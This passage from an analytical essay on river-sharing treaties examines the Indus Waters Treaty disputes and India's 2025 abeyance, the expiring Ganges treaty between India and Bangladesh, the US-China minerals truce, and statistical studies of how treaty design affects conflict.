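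The next year David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American river development agency, proposed that the two countries develop the basin together with the World Bank's help. The Bank's president, Eugene Black, persuaded both prime ministers to negotiate, and the talks took nine years. Joint development would have needed more trust than the two governments had, so the negotiators divided the rivers instead. India got the eastern rivers (Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan got the western ones (Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). *The Indus Waters Treaty* (Ranjan, 2026) gives average flows of about 33 million acre-feet a year for the eastern rivers and 135 million for the western ones, so Pakistan got about 80 percent of the water.

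The western rivers pass through Indian-controlled territory before reaching Pakistan. The treaty lets India use them for households, some farming and hydroelectric plants, but caps the water it can store on them. CSIS's *Can India Cut Off Pakistan’s Indus River Lifeline?* gives the cap as 3.6 million acre-feet, less than 3 percent of the rivers' average annual flow. Most of the plants have to be "run-of-river", meaning they use the water as it arrives and hold back very little. The treaty also restricts the design of each dam, including its gate height and reservoir size. A reservoir built to these rules is too small to hold back a season's water, even if India decided to ignore the treaty.

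Pakistan had to build dams and long canals to replace the water it was giving up with water from the western rivers. India contributed about £62 million in ten annual instalments and kept paying during the two countries' 1965 war. The World Bank and six governments (Australia, Canada, West Germany, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also contributed. The agreement on this funding, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1962), records that the promise of finance influenced Pakistan's decision to sign. Outsiders therefore covered much of the side payment, so neither country bore the full cost of the division.

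### Who decides what

The treaty has three words for disagreements, and each leads to a different decision-maker.

| Name in the treaty | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Any disagreement about the treaty's meaning or a possible breach | The two commissioners, by agreement |
| Difference | Unresolved questions on a list of mainly technical matters, such as dam design | A neutral expert |
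| Dispute | Unresolved questions outside that list, or any that the neutral expert passes on | A court of arbitration |

Each government appoints one commissioner, normally a senior engineer, and the two commissioners form the Permanent Indus Commission. *The Indus Waters Treaty* requires them to meet at least once a year and tour the rivers every five years. Either commissioner can also demand a prompt inspection of a particular site.

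If the commissioners can't settle a question, either of them can ask for a neutral expert, an independent engineer whose decision is binding. The commissioner only has to think that the question is on the technical list. If the question is outside the list, the governments first try to negotiate. Either government can then call for a court of arbitration if it thinks the talks will fail, or if a month has passed since it invited the other to negotiate and it thinks the other is stalling. One government therefore can't block a case by withholding its agreement, as Canada did with the Elk Valley inquiry.

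A full court has seven members. Each government picks two, and the World Bank and other outside institutions help select the other three, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Bank has no say in the court's decisions.

### Baglihar and Kishenganga

The first neutral expert dealt with Baglihar, an Indian dam on the Chenab. Pakistan feared that the reservoir was larger than the power plant needed and that low gates would let India withhold or release water at will. Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, ruled in February 2007, after about a year and a half. He let India keep its gates but told it to lower the dam, raise the turbine intakes and cut the usable storage from 37.5 to 32.6 million cubic metres. India changed the design and opened the plant the following year. Pakistan then complained that India had reduced the river's flow by the way it filled the reservoir, and the two commissioners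 settled this themselves in 2010.

The Kishenganga dispute raised a more legal question. India wanted to divert water from one tributary of the Jhelum through a tunnel to generate power, then release it into another. Pakistan was building its own power plant on the first tributary and would lose some of the water. According to India's Ministry of Water Resources, a seven-member court sat from 2010 and gave its final award on 20 December 2013. In the meantime, the court ordered India not to build anything permanent on the riverbed that would prevent it from restoring the full flow, but let it continue with the tunnel. The court eventually allowed the diversion but required India to leave at least 9 cubic metres a second in the original river.

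In both cases India took part, won permission for its main project and accepted changes to it. But the two forums gave conflicting guidance on silt, which gradually fills reservoirs in the Himalayas. Lafitte, an engineer, thought low outlets were good engineering because an operator can open them to flush out the silt. The court ruled out this kind of flushing at future dams because the same outlets would let India drain and refill a reservoir. Lafitte had been more sympathetic to India's designs, and the judges to Pakistan's fears, which probably explains what each government asked for next.

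### How the procedure jammed

Pakistan also objected to the design of the Kishenganga plant and to Ratle, a larger dam that India planned on the Chenab. It asked for a neutral expert in 2015 but changed its mind. Dialogue Earth's *World Bank drawn into Indus Waters Treaty dispute* reports that Pakistan requested a court of arbitration on 22 August 2016 and India requested a neutral expert on 4 October.

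The treaty gives the World Bank no power to decide which request comes first, according to a World Bank (2018) fact sheet. The Bank started work on both requests, but India objected, and in December 2016 the Bank paused both and urged the governments to agree on one. They failed to agree for more than five years. The delay helped India, which inaugurated the Kishenganga plant in 2018. In October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino, an engineer, as neutral expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the court.

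India argues that the court has no legal existence. Its commissioner considered the dispute technical, which entitled India to a neutral expert, and the treaty bars taking a difference to a court while an expert is dealing with it. The Gleaner adds that a difference can become a dispute only if both commissioners agree or the expert decides it should.

The text does not fully support this last claim. A difference outside the expert's list becomes a dispute without either government's agreement, and either can then ask for a court. Pakistan had also asked for a court first, when no expert was at work. But India has a fair point that two bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same dam. According to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026), even the World Bank thought that running both at once posed "practical and legal challenges". The treaty has no rule for cases where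 one government asks for an expert and the other asks for a court.

India declined to name its two arbitrators, so the court has five members instead of seven. India objected in letters to the World Bank, and the judges unanimously rejected its objections in July 2023. The treaty lets both the court and the neutral expert decide whether they have authority over a dispute, and Lino decided in January 2025 that he did too. India took part in his proceedings until it stopped carrying out the treaty. It has since stayed away from both proceedings, as NDTV's *Rivers Flow, Memories Remain* points out, even though it had argued that the neutral expert was the proper forum.

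### What the court decided about dams

The court has continued to interpret the treaty in India's absence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) summarizes the court's two main rulings on dam design. The Permanent Court of Arbitration is a separate organisation in The Hague that acts as the court's secretariat, although newspapers often call it the court. In August 2025 the judges held that India has a general duty to "let flow" the western rivers, and that the exceptions for power plants must be read narrowly.

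In May 2026 they turned to pondage, the small amount of water a run-of-river plant may store to generate more power when demand is high. The treaty limits pondage to twice what the plant needs to supply its firm power, the output it can reliably produce in the dry season. How much it needs depends on when it is supposed to run.

Suppose 100 cubic metres of water arrive every second. A plant that runs for twelve hours a day has to store the water that arrives in the other twelve, about 4.3 million cubic metres, so India could build a reservoir twice that size, or 8.6 million cubic metres. If India's engineers assume the plant will run for only six hours, it has to store eighteen hours' flow, and the reservoir could hold 13 million. A designer can therefore get a bigger reservoir by assuming a more uneven schedule or larger turbines. The judges ruled that both assumptions must be realistic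 and match how India will run the plant.

### India's abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. On 23 April the Indian cabinet's security committee announced that it would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism".

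Treaty law has no category called abeyance. Chellaney (2025), in *Testing the limits of India’s water diplomacy*, interpreted the word as a warning short of formal suspension or withdrawal. Indian officials have since been blunter. In June 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, said India had "suspended" the treaty (IANS, *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism*, 2026). Ranjan quotes the home minister, Amit Shah, as saying India would never restore it.

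India had formally asked Pakistan to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and again in 2024, citing population growth, its need for clean energy, and terrorism. But under Article XII, the treaty can be amended or ended only by another treaty that both governments ratify. This protects Pakistan, the weaker party, from a forced revision, but it also leaves India with no lawful way to change the terms alone.

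In June 2025 the court held that India's decision did not affect its authority to hear the case. India had consented to arbitration by ratifying the treaty and could not withdraw that consent halfway through. Otherwise any government that expected to lose a case could end it by suspending the treaty.

### Why each legal ground failed

Pakistan then asked the judges whether the treaty was still in force. They held a hearing in April 2026. India did not reply to its invitation or attend, so the judges took its arguments from its letters and public statements. They ruled unanimously for Pakistan on 31 August. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) describes their reasoning in detail.

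The Indian government had described holding the treaty in abeyance as a sovereign right. The court answered that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty simply because it is sovereign, and that states must keep the agreements they make. International law recognises only a few grounds on which a state can suspend a treaty unilaterally.

One of these grounds is material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. India accused Pakistan of refusing to renegotiate. The judges found that the treaty doesn't oblige either side to discuss amendments, and that Pakistan had shown some willingness to discuss them. India also complained that Pakistan kept objecting to Indian dams and starting legal cases. But the treaty gives Pakistan the right to object, and India had not alleged that Pakistan was abusing the procedure.

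The Gleaner makes a different argument about breach, which is that Pakistan violated an essential safeguard by going to a court without India's agreement. Even if Pakistan chose the wrong forum, it is hard to see how this defeated the purpose of a treaty about sharing water. India also kept carrying out the treaty for more than eight years after Pakistan's request.

India's stated reason in 2025 was terrorism, which is also the most politically important one. The judges accepted that the allegation was serious but held that, even if it were true, it would not be a material breach of this treaty, which covers only the use of the rivers. They also found no evidence that attacks had kept India from building power plants on the western rivers. India's supporters point to the preamble, in which the two countries agreed to fix their rights "in a spirit of goodwill and friendship". A preamble can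 help interpret a treaty's articles, but Article XI expressly confines this treaty to water. Keeping water separate from other disputes helped the treaty survive three wars. To many Indians, it also means that India has to keep supplying water to a country they believe sends gunmen across the border.

India argued that circumstances had changed, citing population growth, energy demand, better dam technology, climate change and terrorism. A state can rely on such a change only if nobody foresaw it, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and if the change radically transforms what it still has to do. The court found that none of India's examples met all these conditions. The International Court of Justice took a similarly strict view in 1997, when Hungary tried to justify ending its Danube treaty.

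The court also considered armed conflict, since India and Pakistan had fought for four days in May 2025. It found that there was no armed conflict by the time of the ruling, and that a treaty of this type would stay in operation even during one.

The last possibility was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. This was perhaps the most promising argument for India, because a countermeasure need not concern the same treaty as the original wrong. But India would have needed to show that Pakistan was legally responsible for the attack, and India did not appear before the court. Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible, respect human rights and leave any agreed procedure for settling disputes intact. The court held that India's suspension did not meet these conditions.

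### Limits on the Ratle dam

Pakistan had also asked for immediate limits on Ratle, where India was still building. The neutral expert expects to decide by July 2027 whether the design complies with the treaty. India planned to have most of the important concrete in place before then, and reinforced concrete is very difficult and expensive to remove. The court wanted to avoid a decision that came too late to change the dam.

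The court ordered India not to pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision. India must also report any changes to its construction schedule. According to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), the judges refused two other requests from Pakistan, which wanted them to declare that India was building at its own risk and to order India back into full compliance while they considered the treaty's status.

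India rejected all of the court's rulings the same day. Its foreign ministry said they would have "no effect" on its projects, as The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reported. A limit on concrete is easy to check by satellite, so outsiders should be able to tell whether India is ignoring it, but neither the court nor the World Bank can stop the work.

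### What India has changed on the rivers

India has not cut off the western rivers, because it has nowhere to store the water. According to CSIS, the new plants along the Chenab are run-of-river and would add only a little storage, and some are not due until 2032 or later. Larger reservoirs would take even longer. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* concluded that India could use little more of the western rivers without larger reservoirs. The treaty's limits on what India could build therefore still protect Pakistan, even though India no longer accepts them.

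India can change the timing of the flow. Soon after the Pahalgam attack, its engineers briefly closed the gates at Baglihar, and people walked across parts of the riverbed downstream. A year later, residents told The Tribune that the river there looked normal (*A year after suspension of IWT, Chenab flows unchecked into Pak*, 2026).

The clearest measured disruption came in December 2025. Pakistan's Press Information Department reported that the Chenab fell as low as 870 cubic feet a second between 10 and 16 December, about a fifth of the lowest flow for those dates in the previous ten years. A satellite image from 8 December showed that the reservoir at Baglihar had shrunk. This fits the account in The News' *Sharp drop in Chenab flows raises treaty concerns* that India first released a lot of water and then held the river back, presumably to refill the reservoir. India calls such variations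 normal for a power plant. The storage that Lafitte approved at Baglihar equals about three days of the Chenab's usual low flow in December, so India can disrupt a sowing season there but can't withhold a whole season's water.

The effect is hard to detect over a full season. According to Eastern Eye's *Indus water treaty debate*, which argues India's side, Pakistan's own river authority recorded a surplus from April to September 2025, with inflows of about 122 million acre-feet. A farmer's canal can still be empty in the week of planting, but the total contradicts claims that India has already caused a general shortage.

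Pakistan has also lost information. India no longer supplies river data through the commission, and in August 2025 it sent a flood warning through its embassy instead. When the Chenab dropped again in May 2026, Jamaat Ali Shah, a former Pakistani commissioner, told The News that the cause could be low releases from a dam, maintenance or extra withdrawals into an Indian canal. Under the treaty, Pakistan's commissioner could have demanded an inspection to find out. Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree* (2026) describes the restrictions on the flow as short-lived.

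Construction on the rivers has changed more than their flow. Ranjan reports that India has flushed silt from three reservoirs on the Chenab so they can hold more water, and has accelerated work on four more plants, including Ratle. Two of them, Pakal Dul and Kiru, would help raise hydropower capacity in Jammu and Kashmir by 46 percent by the end of 2026. India had planned these plants before the abeyance, so only the pace of work is new. A planned tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas would be a bigger break with the treaty, because it would move water from a river allotted to Pakistan into one allotted to India. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, says large-scale diversion is years away.

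India also has an easier way to get more water. It still lets about 2 million acre-feet a year from the Ravi flow into Pakistan, and the treaty has always allowed it to keep that water.

### A ruling that nobody can enforce

Pakistan now has a unanimous finding that the treaty is in force, as well as a detailed record of India's arguments and the court's answers. In September 2026, it circulated a letter about the award to members of the UN Security Council. Naho Mirumachi, a water-politics researcher at King's College London, told Business Standard that the ruling carries diplomatic weight and that Pakistan is trying several ways to break the deadlock. Uttam Kumar Sinha, of an Indian defence institute, expects Pakistan to gain sympathy, and possibly aid, from the US and Europe.

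None of this has brought back the data, the inspections or the meetings of the commission. India's position was unchanged in October. The World Bank is not financing either of the disputed plants, so it can't use a loan to pressure India. The treaty is still legally in force, but India refuses to carry it out, so by the measure of stability used here it has broken down.

The drafters were still wise to let a case go ahead without one of the parties, because otherwise India could have stopped the court by refusing to appoint arbitrators, and Pakistan would have had no ruling. But India changed the Baglihar and Kishenganga dams because it had taken part in those cases and still wanted the treaty. When the stronger state no longer wants the treaty, a court can establish who is breaking it, but the consequences depend on whether other governments choose to act. Countries that depend on foreign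 chips can't count on even a ruling, because no treaty lets them take an export control to a neutral expert or arbitrator, and a losing government can block a WTO ruling.

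## Changing, suspending and ending agreements

India had no lawful way to leave the Indus Waters Treaty on its own. It can leave its Ganges treaty with Bangladesh by letting the thirty-year term expire on 12 December 2026. As of 6 December, the two governments had neither agreed to renew the treaty nor begun formal talks.

### How the term affects bargaining

When a treaty has a fixed term, the side that would lose less without a deal can wait longer and ask for more as the deadline approaches. On a river this is usually the upstream state, which still has the water after the treaty expires. Canada was in that position on the Columbia when its prepaid flood protection for the US ran out in 2024.

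A treaty can instead continue until one party gives notice that it is leaving. The 1909 treaty between the US and Canada lets either country leave with a year's notice, and neither has done so in more than a century. The Columbia treaty requires ten years' notice, which is long enough to build a reservoir or a power plant. Under a notice requirement, a government that wants to leave must announce it and take the blame, whereas a fixed-term treaty ends if nobody does anything.

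Scheduled reviews let the parties change the terms without ending the treaty. Their effect depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the old terms continue, the side that prefers them has no reason to accept new ones. If deliveries stop, a review puts as much pressure on the downstream state as an expiry date would.

### The Ganges from 1977 to 1996

India opened the Farakka barrage in 1975, and in 1977 it signed a five-year agreement with Bangladesh on sharing the dry-season flow. According to *The Ganges Water Treaty of 1996 An Analysis* (2022), the agreement guaranteed Bangladesh 80 percent of its scheduled share, or 27,600 cubic feet a second in the driest ten days of the year, no matter how little water reached Farakka.

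Just before the agreement ended, India and Bangladesh agreed on a schedule for the next two dry seasons in the *Indo-Bangladesh Memorandum of Understanding* (1982). They dropped the guarantee and promised only to consult if the flow was exceptionally low. If 40,000 cubic feet a second reached Farakka in late April, for example, Bangladesh would get about 25,100 instead of 27,600.

The memorandum gave experts up to 18 months to choose a way to add water to the river, and a final sharing agreement was to follow immediately. But India wanted a canal from the Brahmaputra and Bangladesh wanted reservoirs in Nepal, and they never agreed on either. No agreement covered the dry season of 1985. A second memorandum, signed that November, expired in 1988, and IMPRI's *Revisiting India* notes that nothing replaced it until 1996.

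Bangladesh therefore went through eight dry seasons without an agreed share. Its gauge at the Hardinge Bridge, downstream of Farakka, recorded less than 10,000 cubic feet a second in late March 1993. At the flows assumed in the 1982 memorandum, India would have released 35,750 at that time of year. Sheikh Rokon, of the Bangladeshi environmental group Riverine People, says in The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India on Ganges water treaty* (2026) that at least three rivers almost dried up. One was the Gorai, which carries fresh water to the Sundarbans mangrove forest and helps keep out seawater. He adds that the Ganges-Kobadak irrigation project, designed to serve an area larger than Berlin, stopped working for lack of water.

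It is hard to say how much of this India caused, because dry weather and withdrawals farther upstream also reduce the flow. The joint teams that measured the river at Farakka had worked under the memoranda, so when the memoranda expired, the two countries also lost their agreed record of how much water each was taking.

The gap between agreements probably weakened Bangladesh's bargaining position too. At the flows that the 1982 memorandum assumed, Bangladesh would get about 61 percent of the water in the driest two months, from 11 March to 10 May, under the 1982 schedule but only about 49 percent under the 1996 formula. In return it got a thirty-year treaty. Both countries also had new governments in 1996 that wanted better relations, so the gap may not fully explain the lower share.

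### What the 1996 treaty leaves out

Under the *Treaty on Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, either side can ask for a review of the formula before the usual five years are up. If a review fails, Bangladesh keeps at least 90 percent of its share, but only "for the period of this Treaty", so the guarantee ends if the treaty expires.

The treaty can be renewed only by mutual consent. It provides no neutral expert or court to settle disputes, which go from a joint committee to the Joint Rivers Commission and then to the two governments. No outsider can therefore order India to keep releasing water during a dispute.

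India seems to have largely upheld the sharing arrangement while the treaty lasted, according to *India and the Ganga Waters Treaty*, even though its own share was below the historical average in almost a third of the ten-day periods. The study also finds that for four-fifths of the treaty period, more water passed the Hardinge Bridge than India had released at Farakka. Neither figure measures how much water Indian states diverted before it reached Farakka. Still, the study suggests that a long treaty term need not make the upstream state careless about its obligations.

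### Where the Ganges talks stand

Bangladesh wants a new treaty rather than a renewal. Its water minister has asked for a longer term and a guaranteed dry-season share, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Bangladesh seeks new Ganges pact with guarantee clause* (2026). webindia123's *India, Bangladesh have structured bilateral mechanism in place for talks* (2026) reports that he wants the guarantee to resemble the one in the 1977 agreement. Jacob's *For Tarique Rahman visit, Dhaka wants new water-share treaty* (2026) reports that another minister said Bangladesh would also seek a larger share of the water.

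India wants more water. *Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) cites officials who say the government plans to let the treaty expire but keep releasing water on the existing terms for now. They want at least 5,000 cubic feet a second more in the driest weeks, to flush silt from the port of Kolkata and keep salt water out of the Sundarbans. That would raise India's guarantee from 35,000 to 40,000. If the river carries 60,000 in mid-April, when India has the guarantee, the extra 5,000 would come out of Bangladesh's share.

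Indian states are adding to the pressure. *Ganga Treaty* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sanjay Kumar Jha, an MP from Bihar, says the negotiators ignored his state's interests in 1996 and the treaty should expire. *Bangladesh dismisses India's concerns on Ganga Water Treaty, seeks renewal* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes another Indian complaint, that the formula rests on flows from 1949 to 1988, which were higher than today's. This is only partly right, because the formula divides whatever actually reaches Farakka, and the old averages mainly illustrate the result. But the guarantees of 35,000 are fixed, so when the river falls, the country whose turn it is to go without a guarantee bears the whole loss.

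The governments have not even agreed on where to talk. India insists on the Joint Rivers Commission, whose last confirmed ministerial meeting was in 2022, after a twelve-year gap. Bangladesh replies that the commission can discuss a treaty but can't conclude one, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). Billah (2026), in a Bangla article for the news site bdnews24, reports that Bangladesh sent India three letters about the treaty and got no answer. Relations have been poor since Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister who signed the treaty for Bangladesh, fled to India during an uprising in 2024, and Bangladesh wants India to send her back.

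The Ganges will still flow into Bangladesh on 13 December. Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* (2026) points out that expiry wouldn't automatically entitle India to stop the flow, and India would still have duties under customary law. The sharing season doesn't start until 1 January, when there is usually plenty of water, and the shortage normally begins in March. If India does as its officials say, Bangladesh may get much the same amount of water as before. But it would get the water as a favour, and India could reduce the supply in any week that the talks went badly.

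Analysts quoted by Billah consider an interim memorandum more realistic than a new treaty. It would at least keep an agreed share in place, but the memoranda of the 1980s also began as interim arrangements.

### The truce between the US and China

The two governments have chosen much shorter terms for their truce over minerals and export controls. In November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, along with the rare-earth controls it had announced in October. It kept the licensing it had introduced that April.

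The main export control that the US suspended in return was its affiliates rule. American companies generally need a licence to supply firms on the Entity List, a US government blacklist. Before the rule, a listed firm's subsidiary could usually still buy American goods if it was not on the list itself. The rule extends the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own at least half, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). For example, American companies would need a licence to supply a company if two listed firms each owned 25 percent of it. The US also lowered a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended port fees on Chinese ships for a year.

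Both governments extended these suspensions in November 2026, but only for about two months.

| Suspended measure | First suspension ended | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls on 16 US entities | 9 November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

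BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the American date, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers China's extension for rare earths, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers the one for American entities, which still need licences for goods with military uses. Because the gallium date is later, China could restore its controls in two steps if talks fail in January, and use the second as a further threat.

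Both sides still acted outside the truce. On 15 November, less than a week after the extensions, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on overseas data centres. China had threatened countermeasures against American restrictions, but on 24 November it extended the gallium suspension. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets this as an effort to avoid escalation after a summit the week before. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

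If the governments do nothing, the restrictions return. The same American document originally suspended the affiliates rule for a year and provided for its automatic return. The Ganges treaty also expires if nobody acts, but unlike the truce it has an intermediate step, under which Bangladesh keeps 90 percent of its water if a review fails.

### Short terms and long terms

A short agreement period suits chips because they change so quickly that any quota, and the units for measuring it, will soon be out of date. Even on the Ganges, where change is slower, both governments now want different terms from those they accepted thirty years ago.

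Frequent renewal also gives each side a regular reason to perform. If China stopped issuing mineral licences, the US could let its restrictions return within weeks, without proving a breach or finding a legal ground for suspension. The truce has lasted more than a year, including a month in which Washington tightened its chip controls. This is some evidence that short terms work, although the truce may have lasted only because both governments feared another round of restrictions.

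Two months is too short to plan around, since even a new gallium plant takes years to build. A manufacturer that knows its supply could stop in January will probably stockpile and look for another supplier, even at a higher price. Each long contract it signs elsewhere makes China's next renewal worth less. Some of this would happen under a long agreement too, but a short one makes it more urgent.

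Bangladesh is also investing in a partial substitute. In May 2026 it approved the Padma Barrage, a $2.8 billion project on its own stretch of the Ganges meant to ease shortages. The barrage can help store and distribute water but still depends on the flow from India, so Bangladesh has much less chance than a gallium buyer of ending its dependence on its upstream supplier.

A government that expects to lose leverage should want a long agreement, because frequent renegotiation favors the side whose leverage is growing. By this reasoning China should want a long exchange of minerals for chips, because its hold on minerals will probably weaken before the US hold on chips does. But China also hopes to make its own advanced chips, and might not want to commit to American ones. The US should prefer short agreements by the same reasoning, but it would lose leverage if China succeeded in making those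 chips. This uncertainty may be why both have settled for two months at a time.

The parties could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to a duty to supply that lasts for decades, while a commission revises the quantities every year or two, much as the US and Mexico use Minutes to adjust the 1944 treaty. The agreement would need default quantities for years when the parties couldn't agree on new ones.

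### Continuing deliveries during talks

A default rule changes what each side loses by waiting. In the earlier worked example, 10 units of water arise upstream. If a treaty gives the downstream state 5 of them for a payment of 40, the upstream state gains 115 a season and the downstream state gains 35. The table shows what each would gain during a season of talks after the treaty expires.

| Default during talks | Upstream state | Downstream state |
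|---|---|---|
| Water and payment stop | 100 | 0 |
| Both continue at 90 percent | 115.75 | 33.75 |
| Both continue in full | 115 | 35 |

If deliveries and payments both stop, the downstream state loses 35 and the upstream state loses only 15, so the downstream state is more likely to accept a bad deal. Continuing both in full removes that pressure. If deliveries continue at 90 percent, the downstream state is still fairly safe, but the upstream state gains slightly from the delay. Negotiators could correct this by cutting the payment more than the delivery. The upstream state would gain more on the Ganges, where Bangladesh pays nothing for the water.

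Such a rule in the 1996 treaty would have obliged India to keep releasing water, as it reportedly planned to do. It might also have made India less willing to sign, since a treaty that continues until both sides agree to change it is nearly permanent. India's frustration with the Indus treaty shows how a government can come to resent such an arrangement. A time limit would be a compromise. For example, deliveries might continue for two dry seasons after expiry, which would give Bangladesh time to negotiate without binding India forever.

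For chips, the default would also have to specify what continues. If the seller only had to supply the same number of chips as last year, the buyer's share would shrink quickly as production grew, and the seller could gain by stalling. A fixed percentage of production would avoid this. But the buyer could use the extra time to stockpile chips and then refuse to compromise. A country that depends on a river can hardly do the same. A seller would therefore probably want a shorter default period for chips than a river state would for water, or a cap on how many chips the buyer could receive before the talks ended.

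## What studies of many river treaties found

Most accounts of river treaties cover a few famous rivers, often because something went wrong there. To get a fairer picture, political scientists have compared hundreds of treaties to see whether those with inspectors, penalties or flexible formulas lead to fewer disputes. Their results support penalties fairly consistently but conflict on joint commissions and dispute procedures.

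### The two main databases

Oregon State University's Transboundary Freshwater Dispute Database records what each water treaty contains, such as a joint commission or a rule on monitoring. It also lists events, or reported occasions when two countries cooperated or clashed over water. Coders note each event's date, river basin and issue, and score it on the scale from minus 7 (war) to plus 7 (voluntary union) that Zeitoun and Warner reproduce.

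The Issue Correlates of War project records disagreements over shared rivers, which it calls "river claims." A claim begins when one government officially objects to another's use of a river, and coders then follow it through any talks, mediation, threats and settlement. The claims that researchers had coded by about 2010 ran from 1900 to 2001 and mainly covered the Americas, western Europe and the Middle East. They did not include the Indus or the Ganges.

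In *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources* (2003), Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano searched the Oregon State events from 1948 to 1999 for warning signs of conflict. Of the 1,831 events, 1,228 were cooperative and 507 involved conflict. In *Conflicto y cooperación en la gestión de las cuencas internacionales*, an article from around the same time, Wolf counted 37 violent disputes and 157 treaties. Thirty of the disputes were between Israel and its neighbours, and the other seven are too few to show much about what causes violence.

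Many factors often assumed to cause conflict, including a dry climate, were only weakly related to it. Wolf's explanation is that conflict becomes more likely when a basin changes faster than its institutions can absorb, for example when one country builds a dam without an agreement with its neighbours. This suggests that treaties matter, but it doesn't show which parts of them do.

### Treaty features and armed disputes

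Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied the countries that signed 315 river agreements between 1950 and 2002. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether a new militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) began in each year. They scored each treaty from zero to four, with one point each for monitoring, a procedure for resolving conflicts, enforcement, and an international organisation to oversee the treaty. The median score was one.

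Countries with higher-scoring treaties had fewer armed disputes. Tir and Stinnett report that a treaty with all four features reduces the probability of a dispute by 71 percent compared with a treaty that has none. That figure looks too high. In their regression, each extra feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84, so four features multiply them by about 0.5 (0.84⁴). The probability can't fall by a larger proportion than the odds, so the reduction is at most about half. The 71 percent seems to express the fall as a share of the risk under a treaty with two features. The margin of error for the corrected estimate runs from about 16 to 70 percent.

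The estimate for a perfect score also relies on very few treaties. Only 7 percent of the treaties had an enforcement provision, so at most 7 percent could have had all four features. Because the score weights the features equally, it can't show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

Tir and Stinnett count all disputes between countries, whether over water or something else, such as a border. They defend this choice by arguing that quarrels over water can damage relations in general. But including all disputes makes their result harder to interpret, since a river treaty may have had nothing to do with many of them.

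Tir and Stinnett also argue that these features help most where water is scarce. They estimate that a full set of them reduces the risk of a dispute by 56 percent in very dry conditions and by 37 percent where water is abundant. But the statistical term that produces this difference is smaller than its standard error, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Which provisions help settle a claim

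*The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes* (Mitchell and Zawahri, 2015) combined the river claims with Oregon State's data on treaty contents to test provisions separately and count only force used over the river itself. Provisions for information exchange and enforcement worked best. Countries whose treaties had them were less likely to turn a claim into an armed dispute and more likely to settle it by negotiation. Enforcement provisions were also associated with more attempts at settlement by third parties and better compliance with the agreements reached.

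Countries that shared a river basin organisation, such as a joint commission, were more likely to reach an agreement in peaceful negotiations, but also more likely to have armed disputes and less open to help from a third party. One possible reason is that governments set up commissions on the rivers they quarrel over most. Another is that members of a commission settle the easier disagreements themselves and have nowhere to take the harder ones.

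A decade later, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, still found that the evidence on how these institutions manage conflict was inconclusive. They stress data exchange, prior notification and dispute resolution, so what a commission does may matter more than whether it exists. Karreth and Tir (2018), in *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, argue that treaties with elaborate institutions depend on capable bureaucracies in the member states.

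Marit Brochmann and Paul Hensel used the river claims to study when countries negotiate and whether the talks succeed. *Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Dinar, Katz and colleagues, 2014) summarises Brochmann and Hensel's 2009 paper as finding that a treaty does not necessarily prevent a grievance, but that countries that already have a treaty often resolve the grievance peacefully. Claims were also less likely to begin between two democracies, and those that did begin were more likely to lead to peaceful attempts at settlement. In a 2011 paper on how well negotiations work, Brochmann and Hensel found no clear effect of democracy.

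### Formulas and variable rivers

Dinar and colleagues tested allocation formulas as well as institutions. Their study, a World Bank working paper that became a journal article in 2015, covers treaties ratified between 1948 and 2001. The regressions include only the 141 of 221 country pairs that had at least one recorded event about water quantity after signing. The outcome is each pair's average event score, adjusted so that extreme events count for much more than routine ones. The average pair scored 54, with a standard deviation of 57. Because the Oregon State scale counts signing a treaty as strong cooperation, a pair that repeatedly signed agreements and ignored them could score well.

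Dinar and colleagues call a formula specific if it states how to divide the water, and flexible if the shares can change with the supply. A percentage split is both specific and flexible, a fixed volume is only specific, and a promise to consult is only flexible. The table shows sums of the relevant coefficients from their fullest model.

| Formula | Example | Score compared with a treaty that has no formula |
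|---|---|---|
| Specific only | Fixed volume | 62 points lower |
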